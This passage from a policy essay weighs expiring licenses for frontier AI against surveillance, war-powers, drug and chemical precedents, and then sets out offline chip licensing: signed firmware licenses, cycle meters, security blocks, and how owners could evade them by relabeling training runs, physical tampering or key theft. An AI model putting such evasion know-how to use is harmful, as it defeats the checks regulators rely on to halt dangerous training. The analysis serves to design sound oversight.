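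This delay may have made the lapse easier to accept. A senator who distrusted Pulte could vote against an extension in June knowing that collection would probably continue until March. The delay cannot be the whole explanation, since Congress let the chemical program expire without one. But because of it, the 2026 lapse does not show that Congress was willing to stop the surveillance. Under the silence test, Section 702 is default-off only after a delay of up to a year.

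### The court that objected and approved

The program now runs on the court's yearly approval, so the court's renewal is the one that matters. In March 2026 the court renewed its approval despite finding a fault. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of the collected data without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires.

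Of the renewals described here, this one is the closest to what an AI authority would do, because an independent body reviewed someone else's permission every year against requirements it could check. The judges noticed that safeguards were missing but still allowed another year of surveillance.

The approval may have been reasonable. The ruling is secret, and the court may have ordered the agencies to fix the filters. The judges also had to consider the harm a refusal could do. The program contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing, according to a government figure that KIOS reports. Refusing to renew it over a fault in its search tools could therefore look reckless. An AI authority could face much the same choice if a developer's models had become important to national defense and its latest safety case had a serious gap.

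An option between full renewal and lapse might help. Section 702 allows approvals of up to a year, which suggests that the court could have granted a shorter one and made the agencies return with corrected filters. An AI authority could likewise renew a license for two weeks while the developer repaired a failed safeguard, or renew it for training but not for internal use. The developer would then have a reason to make the repair quickly, and officials could act on a doubt without stopping the whole project.

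### What the deadline did for the debate

A common argument for expiry dates is that they force disclosure. Whoever wants to keep a power has to justify it at each renewal, and opponents get a chance to ask what has happened since the last one. Without an expiry date, a legislature may never return to the subject.

The fight over Section 702 gives the argument some support. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a version lasting until April 2029. The bill would have the intelligence director's office review every FBI search for an American's information each month, and it included criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. Supporters of the program probably would not have offered these changes if the law had been permanent. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

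The deadline was less effective at getting the court's ruling released. The administration says officials review such rulings for release within 180 days, a period that ended on September 13. The ruling was still secret when Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. Meanwhile, intelligence officials were pressing Congress to renew the law by the end of the year. An expiry date gives lawmakers leverage to demand a document, but someone has to be willing to let the permission lapse if the document isn't released. An AI statute could avoid that confrontation by requiring the previous review to be published before the permission can be renewed.

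Deadlines can also make decisions worse. In mid-April, after the five-year extension failed in the House, three House Democrats complained that Republicans had tried to force it through in the middle of the night, with ambiguous text and no consultation. They opposed the bill, but a ten-day extension followed by a 45-day one suggests that Congress was mostly trying to get past the next deadline.

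A bill that has to pass also attracts unrelated proposals. The House version would have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. By November, Senator Mark Warner thought Section 702 could be renewed that year only by attaching it to a larger bill. Reform groups replied that adding it to the annual defense bill would deprive Congress of a separate vote on warrants. If Congress had to renew AI licenses itself, a decision about whether a training run was safe could similarly end up inside a spending bill.

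### The 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a time limit on military action that Congress has not authorized. It requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of starting the action and to end it within 60 days unless Congress approves it. The president can claim another 30 days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. President Trump notified Congress on March 2, so the limit fell on May 1. That day he wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reports that the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and that more than 50,000 American service members remained in the region.

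Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued slightly differently the day before, saying that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock. The difference mattered when American strikes resumed on July 7. If the clock had paused on April 7, 36 of the 60 days were gone and the remaining 24 would have run out on July 31. If the first conflict had instead ended, the president could claim a new 60 days. Reuters' *Trump Sends Congress Formal Notice That Iran Conflict Has Resumed* reports that the administration took the second view. The new limit was September 8, counted from the president's July 10 letter.

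Critics rejected both versions. Jewish Insider's *Democrats denounce Trump's return to Iran war* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Kaine argued the conflict had continued through the ceasefire. In his view, the permission had expired on May 1 and no later letter could revive it. The war was still unresolved in November, more than two months after the later of the two limits.

Presidents before Trump also got around the law this way. Telegraph India's *Trump administration says Iran ceasefire 'terminated' hostilities as war powers deadline looms* notes that presidents of both parties have repeatedly announced new 60-day clocks when fighting stopped and resumed. Others have argued that their operations were never "hostilities", as the Obama administration did about its 2011 air campaign in Libya. Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump's administration declared the Iran war "terminated" to dodge a legal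 bullet* cites David Janovsky of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thinks the law has been fairly ineffective at constraining presidents over its 50 years.

Once a president has redefined the clock, the burden of acting moves back to the people who want the activity to stop. The Iran war should have stopped on May 1 if Congress did nothing. Instead, the default-off rule became in practice a contested halt power, and the war's opponents had to find majorities to end it. In June both chambers passed a resolution directing the president to withdraw, but it was a type that does not go to the president for signature, and its legal force is disputed. The House passed another on July 23, by 214 votes to 208. The Senate rejected that one by 49 to 50 on September 24, the fourteenth time it had considered a war powers resolution on Iran, according to Báo Mới's *Thượng viện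 Mỹ bác nghị quyết chấm dứt chiến dịch Iran*, a Vietnamese news report. It rejected another by 48 to 51 in November, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

An AI developer could avoid renewal if its permission were tied to a "training run". On day 89 of a 90-day license, it could save a checkpoint, declare the run over, and start a "new" run from that checkpoint the next morning. It could also describe further training as testing or maintenance. To prevent this, a statute could give each developer a single license that expires on a fixed calendar date and covers all training above a threshold, whatever the developer calls it. Computation used before and after a pause would count toward the same total.

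The definition also matters less if someone other than the license holder applies it. Presidents have been able to decide for themselves, at least at first, whether hostilities exist. An AI developer would have a weaker position, since a regulator could disagree and go to court. But if the government ran the project or depended on it, the officials responsible for enforcing the date might, like the developer, want to read the definition generously.

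### When permissions lapse

| Permission | Who has to renew it | Who bears the cost of a lapse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | The president alone | The president, who loses the powers | About 570 renewals of the 42 continued emergencies; five lapses among all 90 |
| Section 702, the statute | Congress and the president | Intelligence agencies, but only after the court's approval ends | Extended from 2008; lapsed on June 12, 2026 |
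| Section 702, the yearly approval | A court | Intelligence agencies | Approved in March 2026 despite an objection |
| War beyond 60 days | Congress | The president and the armed forces | The president declared the war over, then restarted the clock |
| Chemical security program | Congress and the president | Mostly people near chemical plants | Lapsed on July 28, 2023 |

The number of people who have to agree seems to explain much of this record. A president can continue an emergency with one signature and almost always does. Both laws that lapsed needed approval from the House and the Senate to be renewed, and a minority or a single senator could use the deadline to demand something else. None of the lapses in the table happened because the authority examined the activity and found it too dangerous to continue.

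Renewal of an AI license may become automatic if one official can grant it. Requiring many signatures would make licenses lapse more often, but the lapses may have little to do with which training runs are dangerous. A legislature that saw safe projects stop over unrelated quarrels might abolish the expiry dates.

Like the ease of renewal, the immediate harm from a lapse encourages authorities to renew. A president who lets an emergency end immediately gives up sanctions on a foreign government. When the chemical program ended, the added danger was spread over many people, most of whom would never notice it. If an AI license lapsed, the developer's chips would sit idle at once and its customers might be cut off, while the benefit of stopping would be avoiding an accident. In this respect AI licenses are more like emergencies than like chemical security, so an authority should expect constant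 pressure to renew.

Authorities find it harder to renew out of routine when outsiders can check whether the criterion has been met. Whether relations with Iran are "normalized" is a matter of opinion, so the same sentence can justify a renewal every year. By contrast, the surveillance court could check whether analysts had recorded a reason for each search, and it found that some had not. Outsiders could also check whether a developer has shown that its model cannot reach the internet from a test environment, or that every running copy is accounted for. Routine renewal is most likely when the criterion is whether a model would deceive its developers, because that is much harder to check.

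Even a clear criterion leaves officials free to approve an applicant who has failed it. A statute could take that choice away by barring full-term renewal after certain test failures and allowing only a short extension for repairs. It would also need to limit the number of extensions. Otherwise the authority could grant one after another, as Congress did with Section 702 in the spring of 2026, and the developer could finish its training run before the repairs were done.

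## What happened when the default was reversed for medicines and chemicals

The closest American precedents for a default-off rule on AI are two laws that require companies to wait for a government decision before selling a new product. Before 1962 a company could sell a new medicine if the government let a deadline pass, and before 2016 the same was true of a new industrial chemical. Both laws control entry to a market, so they are better evidence about a first license than about a renewal.

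### The 60-day clock

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, dissolved an antibiotic in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. According to *Certified Safe*, the company's laboratory had checked only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. It killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the agency relied on a labeling violation, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not.

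Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling, so the law was a form of deemed approval.

### How Frances Kelsey held off thalidomide

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA as a medical officer on August 1, 1960. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalls that only 12 or 13 medical officers reviewed new drugs, several of them half-time. In early September her supervisors gave her an application from the Merrell company for a sleeping pill called thalidomide, because she was new and they expected it to be easy.

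Under the 60-day rule, the reviewers' only useful option short of rejecting the drug was to declare the application incomplete and list what was missing. The company then had to send more material, which started a new 60 days. On day 59 of every application, the agency checked that a letter had gone out if anyone had concerns. Kelsey understood that the FDA had once approved a drug by accident because it missed a deadline.

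Three people reviewed the thalidomide application, any one of whom could hold it up, and all three found problems. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes their verdict that it was "incomplete in many respects". The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed that the company had mistranslated some of the German documents. Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence, which relied on anecdotes, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

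Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses (Warsh, 2018), and West Germans were taking a million doses a day. Joseph Murray, a Merrell executive, phoned, wrote to and visited Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer. On May 25, 1961, Kelsey wrote to him that the company seemed to have known of evidence of nerve damage and not disclosed it in the application. She later recalled that he thought the letter "slightly libelous" (quoted in WTOP, *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, 2024).

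In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz connected thalidomide with babies born without arms. By then companies had sold it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. American reviewers had held the drug back for about 14 months, or seven 60-day periods, since Merrell applied to sell it. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Kelsey could block thalidomide without knowing about the birth defects, because she only had to show that the company had not proved the drug safe. Under a halt power, she would have needed evidence of harm that nobody yet had. But the rule she worked under approved a drug automatically if the regulator did not object. The case is good evidence for putting the burden of proof on the applicant and for hiring stubborn reviewers. It is weaker evidence on whether a regulator's silence should count as approval, because the reviewers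 never let an application go unanswered.

The clock also applied only to sales. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, explains that before 1962 a company could freely distribute an unapproved drug to qualified investigators if it labeled the drug as investigational. Merrell distributed thalidomide this way, and by the FDA's later count, nearly 20,000 Americans received it. *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the United States to the drug.

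For AI, the equivalent of those trials is internal use, which a license for public release alone would leave unrestricted.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill largely to lower drug prices, but it lacked support until thalidomide made drug safety urgent. Congress removed most of the price provisions and passed the rest on October 10, 1962.

The amendments ended automatic approval. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and a drug stayed off the market if the agency missed the deadline. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, but that requirement would not have kept out thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The amendments addressed the 17 births by requiring companies to send the FDA their studies from the start of research, so the agency could supervise a drug before anyone applied to sell it.

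An approval granted under the amendments has no end date. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) allows the government to withdraw an approval only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing, although it may suspend one immediately if it finds an imminent hazard to public health. In the terms used for AI licenses, a new drug is default-off until the FDA approves it and default-on afterward.

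The treatment of older drugs shows the problems that can arise without an end date. The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* deemed existing applications approved on the day the law took effect. The FDA then had to review some 3,400 products, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, to find out which ones worked. By 1984 it had judged about a thousand ineffective and still had not finished.

Some drug makers fought the new law. One company, which sold products containing a citrus fruit extract, offered no adequate trials when the FDA asked for proof that they worked. After the agency withdrew its approvals, the company claimed an exemption for drugs already on sale in 1962. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1973, eleven years after the law passed.

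An AI licensing law would face the same problem with models that developers had already trained. If Congress deemed them approved indefinitely, the authority would have to reopen each approval and defend its decision in court. If Congress instead gave each model a two-year license, developers would have to submit evidence to renew it, and those that had none would lose their permission without the government having to sue.

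### Did the law cut the number of new drugs?

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from the 1962 law is a 1973 article by the economist Sam Peltzman. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient not sold before. Companies introduced more than 40 a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of roughly 60%.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years up to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the recent size of the prescription market. Given the market figures for later years, the equation predicted about as many new drugs as before 1962, so he attributed practically the whole fall to the amendments. He also checked whether doctors abandoned fewer of the new drugs after trying them, as they should have if the amendments were keeping useless drugs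 out. He found no clear improvement, and he estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

Castro (2026) makes both parts of that complaint about AI in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, but accepts that the worries about hacking are legitimate.

Peltzman's critics dispute how much of the fall in new drugs the law caused. The number had been dropping since the late 1950s, before Congress acted. Some researchers thought the industry had used up the easier discoveries, which an equation based on market size could not account for. Thalidomide itself probably made companies and doctors more cautious. FDA officials argued that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones.

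In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared drug development in the United States with that in Britain, which had no comparable requirement to prove effectiveness at the time. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but it leaves much of the decline unexplained. Britain also began safety reviews after thalidomide, so it is an imperfect comparison.

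Another difficulty is that the FDA had built much of its system for judging effectiveness before the 1962 law, according to Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency. If so, the years Peltzman used as his "before" period included some of the regulation whose effect he wanted to measure. The statute itself may have changed less than he thought, and regulation as a whole may have cost more.

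None of these estimates isolates the effect of reversing the default, because Congress changed the required evidence in the same law. The evidence was probably the more expensive part. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024) points out that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments companies have to run before the agency decides. If Congress had kept the 60-day rule but still demanded large trials, many of the missing drugs would presumably still not have reached the market. The drafter of an AI law can likewise combine a strict default with a modest criterion for reauthorization.

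The reversal has lasted for more than sixty years. When companies and patients complained about slow reviews, Congress did not bring back automatic approval. In 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, and reviews became much faster. However, Carpenter and two colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems.

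### Chemicals: from 90 days of silence to a required finding

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical. Under the original law, the company could go ahead if the EPA did nothing in that time.

The law did not require companies to test a chemical first, and most did not. GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could demand tests only if it had some evidence of a possible risk, which is hard to get without tests. By then, the agency had acted to reduce the risk from roughly one in nine of the 32,000 chemicals that companies had submitted since 1979. Its inaction on the others was poor evidence that they were harmless, though perhaps most were. When a company knew little about its own chemical, officials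 had few grounds to object.

Congress reversed this default in June 2016. The EPA now has to rule on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may proceed. If it lacks the information to decide, or thinks there may be a risk, it has to restrict the chemical or keep it off the market until it knows more. The EPA still has 90 days to decide and can extend that to 180. If it misses the deadline, it refunds the company's fee and must still decide, but the chemical remains illegal to sell in the meantime.

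The queue grew almost immediately, and by early 2017 more than 600 chemicals were awaiting a decision, about twice the normal number. In August of that year the EPA announced that it had cleared the backlog, but it fell behind again. GAO reported in 2023 that since 2017 the agency had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days, and partly blamed poor workforce planning. In May 2025 the EPA said that more than 500 new chemicals were past their deadlines and that it would move over 130 staff to clear backlogs in its chemical and pesticide programs.

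Part of the reason is that officials must now write a finding and be ready to defend it. Before 2016, they could look briefly at a chemical that seemed harmless and let the 90 days run out. The official figures also understate the wait, because companies often agree to pause the review period while they supply more data. They have good reason to agree if the alternative is a restriction.

The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, says delays in reviewing new chemicals lead companies to launch products abroad first. It also argues that customers keep using older chemicals while safer replacements await review. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could delay safety fixes to AI models in the same way.

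Pressure on the reviewers increased as well. EPA scientists complained that managers had pushed them to play down the risks of new chemicals, and in 2024 the agency's inspector general found that managers had retaliated against some of them for dissenting. Reviewers become the obvious target for pressure, such as the phone calls Kelsey received, when a product cannot be sold without their findings.

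Attempts at reform have focused on speed. The House committee responsible for the law held a hearing on it in January 2025, and a year later its Republican leaders released a draft bill meant to make new chemical reviews quicker and more predictable. Congress could speed up reviews without changing the default by paying for more staff or narrowing what they have to examine. It could also let companies proceed when the EPA misses a deadline, but that would restore the 1976 rule.

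Congress extended the fees that help pay for these reviews only until December 11, 2026. If Congress let them lapse, the EPA would have less money to review chemicals, but companies would still need its finding. An AI law that paid its reviewers through a temporary fee would have the same weakness, and a legislature could halt licensing by failing to renew that funding.

### Carpenter's conditions

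In a 2024 paper, Carpenter examined whether an FDA for AI could work. He defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. A company has to experiment on its product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. The chemicals law only partly fits this definition, since the EPA has the veto but companies often submit no test results. This probably accounts for some of the EPA's delays, because its scientists have to estimate what the company did not measure.

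*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) groups the conditions for success under scope, observability and enforceability. AI so far meets few of these conditions, most of which medicines now meet after a century of practice.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulated product is clear | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| The responsible firm is known | The sponsor of the application | A few large developers today, perhaps many small ones later |
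| Tests can measure the likely harms | Decades of data on, for example, liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| The regulator can see the tests | Companies register drugs before human trials | Developers may not document internal tests |
| Unapproved activity is hard to hide | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies help | Large data centers are visible, but developers can move abroad |

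Carpenter considers the lack of measurable harms perhaps the most serious obstacle. He illustrates it with a formula that insurers use for total losses over a period t:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

N(t) is the number of harmful events in that period, and each Y is the loss from one event. In the simplest version, the average total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. For a drug that may damage the liver, a trial with thousands of patients gives a decent estimate of both. Nobody has observed an AI system taking control of a power grid, so there are no data for estimating either.

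He suggests that regulators borrow from war games and write out in detail how catastrophes could unfold, a practice he calls speculative pathology. This should make them less likely to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell cite a warning from finance, where regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the strictest possible rule because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

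If a default-off rule requires the developer to prove that a model is safe, and nobody knows how to prove it, a strict authority would refuse every application and the licensing requirement would amount to a ban. A lenient authority would accept whatever tests existed. A statute that requires only that a model be "safe" leaves that choice to whoever runs the agency.

The FDA has often handled the problem by accepting substitute measures. It approves many cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter thinks researchers' success in breaking a model's safeguards might be a similar measure for AI. An authority that renewed licenses every 90 days would need such measures because it could not wait for real harm to appear. But drug researchers still argue about whether some medicines approved on the basis of such measures benefit patients.

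The first condition in the table would not hold in a fast takeoff. Carpenter notes that if models began to produce new models, the number of products could grow very rapidly, and that reviewers miss more dangers when they have more products to examine. An authority might cope better if it licensed the developer and its computing power, since those would multiply more slowly than the models.

The drug record also supports making licenses expire, though Carpenter does not make this argument. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company completes further studies. According to research he cites, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008 five years later. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten commitments were late by the end of 2020. Before approval, a company hurries to give the FDA its data because it cannot sell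 the drug until it does. After approval, the agency has to press the company for data. A license that expired after 90 days would keep an AI developer in the position of an applicant, with a reason to supply data promptly.

Needing approval for their next drug gives companies another reason to behave well. AI developers release new models often, so a one-time approval might give an authority some of the same influence. That influence would be weaker over a developer that expected its current model to be decisive.

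Carpenter leaves open the possibility of approval rules for AI. American drug regulation began with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, and the tests that approvals now depend on took decades to develop. He proposes learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports. He also expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because laboratories and professions have not yet organized themselves around them. But he concedes that some catastrophes might be hard to recover from, which could justify stricter rules at the start. The FDA's process took half a century, which would probably be too slow if a takeoff came within a few years.

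### Where the comparison fails

A late review of a medicine or a chemical keeps a new product off the market but does not close a factory. Merrell lost sales while the FDA's questions delayed it, but it did not have to shut down anything it was already running, as a company would if its AI license lapsed.

If an authority had the EPA's record and finished only 10% of renewals on time, ten developers with 90-day licenses would get about 37 of their 41 or so yearly renewals late, and almost every frontier training run in the country would stop repeatedly because of paperwork. Congress has put up with overdue chemical reviews for years, but it would be very unlikely to accept these stoppages for long. It would either pay for a much larger staff or keep expired licenses in force until the authority caught up.

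An AI authority might do better than the EPA because it would deal with a handful of applicants instead of hundreds of chemicals. Its reviewers could also follow the same developer from one renewal to the next, rather than starting from an empty file every 90 days. But a model in training, unlike a chemical, would change while it was under review.

The two laws also left research largely free to continue. A drug company could keep studying a medicine while the FDA considered its application, and the chemicals law exempts small quantities used only for research. Peltzman's missing drugs were products that companies did not bring to market. A license requirement for frontier training would stop the research itself, including some of the work that might show whether a model is safe. That would be a heavier burden than either law imposed on its industry, but people who fear a takeoff inside a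 developer's laboratory want the halt to cover research.

A rejected medicine is also fairly harmless. Carpenter and Ezell observe that it sits on a shelf, where few people would want to steal it, whereas somebody could steal an unreleased model or use it unsafely. They therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, for certain later modifications, and even for operating the data centers that store the models. Drug laws are a poor guide here. Unsold pills cannot copy themselves or develop the next drug, as a model might, so the FDA could safely concentrate on the point of sale.

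## Chips that stop working without a fresh license

When a developer's license lapses, its chips keep running until somebody switches them off. A cooperative developer may need days to do that, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and one that hides its training may never do it. Offline licensing is a proposal to build the expiry into the chips. A regulator signs a digital license that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the license, does the work, and stops until its owner supplies a new license.

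*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button". The name is a little misleading, because the chip stops if the regulator does nothing. Offline licensing therefore passes the silence test. It would mainly shorten the compliance stage of a halt. It would also stop model copies that the developer had lost track of, provided they ran on licensed chips.

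### The firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes about the simplest version possible, which changes only the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. A chip license is a small file containing the chip's ID, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles (10¹⁵ in his example). Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a chip's work, so counting them roughly measures how long the chip has run. This file is separate from the developer's legal license, which might cover thousands of chips for months.

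The regulator signs each license file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. An owner can read the license, but changing a single digit invalidates its signature.

The chip then goes through these steps:

1. When it starts, it checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature.
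2. It searches its permanent memory for a license with the right chip ID, a higher serial number than any it has used before, a sensible allowance and the regulator's signature.
3. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computing.
4. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that the same license will not work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

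Renewing the licenses doesn't require an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data center could email the regulator a list of chip IDs and carry the licenses in on a disk.

The design depends on three security features. Firmware verification keeps an owner from loading software that skips the license check. Rollback protection keeps the owner from reinstalling the manufacturer's older firmware, which has a genuine signature but no license check. The chip also needs permanent memory that its owner cannot rewrite, or one license could be used forever. Petrie would also like chips to produce signed reports of their firmware version and the licenses they have used, but he ranks this as less important.

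Petrie estimates that existing chips with these features could support the scheme within a year. He allows three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Nvidia's product brief for its H100, a widely used AI chip, lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection requires secure memory, so he infers that the H100 has all three features. But he was working from public documents, which don't include the amount of secure memory that is free. His estimate is a reasonable basis for asking Nvidia's engineers to try the scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme would work.

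### How much work should a license allow?

Suppose a law requires a cluster to stop within a week after the regulator stops issuing chip licenses. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list the right size for a license among the open questions. For a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a week's allowance is

604,800 seconds × 1.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.03 × 10¹⁵ cycles

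Petrie's sample license would therefore last 6.8 days. But a chip with no other license would stop if the next one arrived a minute late, so it needs a reserve, which counts toward the week. If a license lasts L days and the next one arrives when r days of work remain, the chip can run for up to L + r days after the regulator stops issuing licenses. A failure of the licensing system is certain not to stop the chip if it lasts up to r days, but a longer one might.

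All three choices below meet the one-week limit. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory for recording used licenses. The last column assumes that a chip has 100 spare bits and that each license permanently uses up one.

| Each license lasts | Allowance in cycles | Reserve | Outage the chip always survives | Time until 100 bits run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
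| 7 days | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | None | None | 23 months |
| 3.5 days | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 11 months |
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 6 days | 6 days | 100 days |

Daily licenses are best for the cluster's reliability, but they might use up an existing chip's memory within months. Petrie suggests an alternative for chips that lack secure memory. The chip generates a random number each time it needs permission, and the regulator signs a reply valid only for that number. The chip then needs no record of old licenses, but its owner has to contact the regulator whenever the chip restarts.

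The week in this calculation is a week at full speed. A developer could run its chips at half speed for two weeks, but would get no more training out of them. A limit in calendar days would need a clock inside the chip that the owner could not set back. Under Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. The regulator would have to replace those licenses without letting owners stockpile them by reporting false power cuts.

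The run in the earlier example used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a week's reserve would also allow 1.75 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the threshold for the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. For the chips to stop when the developer's legal license expired on day 90, the regulator would have to issue the last daily chip license on day 83 and let the reserve run down. If it renewed the legal license in time, the chips would not stop.

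Until day 83, a computer would presumably issue the daily chip licenses automatically. Nobody would reconsider the danger each day, so the licenses would not shorten the 90-day legal term to one day. They would, however, let officials carry out an emergency order without relying on the developer to obey it.

### Other designs

Petrie's paper builds on two reports from January 2024. One is a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. As O'Gara and colleagues explain, the RAND scheme has three parts: a license, a meter, and a throttle that limits the chip when the license runs out. The meter could count energy, elapsed time, multiplications, or data sent between chips, and counting several would make cheating harder. The throttle could slow just one function instead of stopping the whole chip. Intel already does something similar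 commercially through its On Demand program, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor.

The other report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where required, it had a current operating license from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make this secure enough. CNAS would start with firmware on exported chips, then make tampering leave visible traces, and only later try to make the chips tamper-proof.

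Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious design, which *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes partly as a basis for international agreements on AI. A processor on the device would check each computation against rules that might limit its size or type as well as require a license. According to *flex HEGs memo* (2024), it must be impractical to bypass the check and still have a usable device, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. An authority could use flexHEGs to ban large training runs while allowing other work, whereas the firmware design only lets it turn a chip on or off. But a processor that judges computations is more complicated than a meter that counts down to zero, and it would probably take longer to build and have more flaws.

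*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of copies of the simple meter on each chip. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small operation that the chip needs, such as routing data. A block has no allowance when the chip powers on, and it stops the operation it controls whenever its allowance runs out. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy roughly 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

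### Old chips and tampering

Many chips already in use have no license checks, and a law passed tomorrow would have to cover them. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the new firmware, or make it a condition of buying more export-controlled chips or keeping a warranty. That would probably work on the leading developers, which are few, well known and always in need of more chips. It would not work on someone who bought chips secretly to avoid a halt. Hardware versions would take even longer to spread, because manufacturers need years to design a chip and customers keep using the old ones. If a takeoff might come within a few years, the checks have to be in place before anyone is sure they are needed. CNAS points out that a government could install them and leave them unused.

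Owners can also attack the hardware. Petrie concedes that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so an attack that takes an expert a week per chip is of little use. The 2025 design is meant to make such attacks even less practical. An attacker usually needs only one success, but here each chip has thousands of blocks, and the attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them, then do the same to the next chip. Petrie aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, which is easier than stopping a government that openly takes chips apart.

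How much protection the chips need depends on who owns them. An American regulator could send inspectors to an American data center, so it might be enough for tampering to leave visible traces. If two rival governments used the scheme to enforce a treaty, each would have to assume that the other's best engineers were trying to get around it. CNAS says that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

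### Who holds the keys

Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can produce unlimited chip licenses. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to approve firmware with no license check. In Petrie's 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so if the matching private keys were destroyed or lost, every chip that depended on them would stop permanently.

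His main defense is to divide control, so that several regulators have to sign each license. If k of n regulators must sign, a thief needs k keys, but n − k + 1 refusals stop the chips. With nine regulators and six required signatures, a thief needs six keys, while the chips stop if four regulators do nothing or lose their keys. Raising k makes theft harder but accidental shutdown more likely. Keeping backup copies of the keys in different places reduces the risk of loss but gives thieves more copies to steal.

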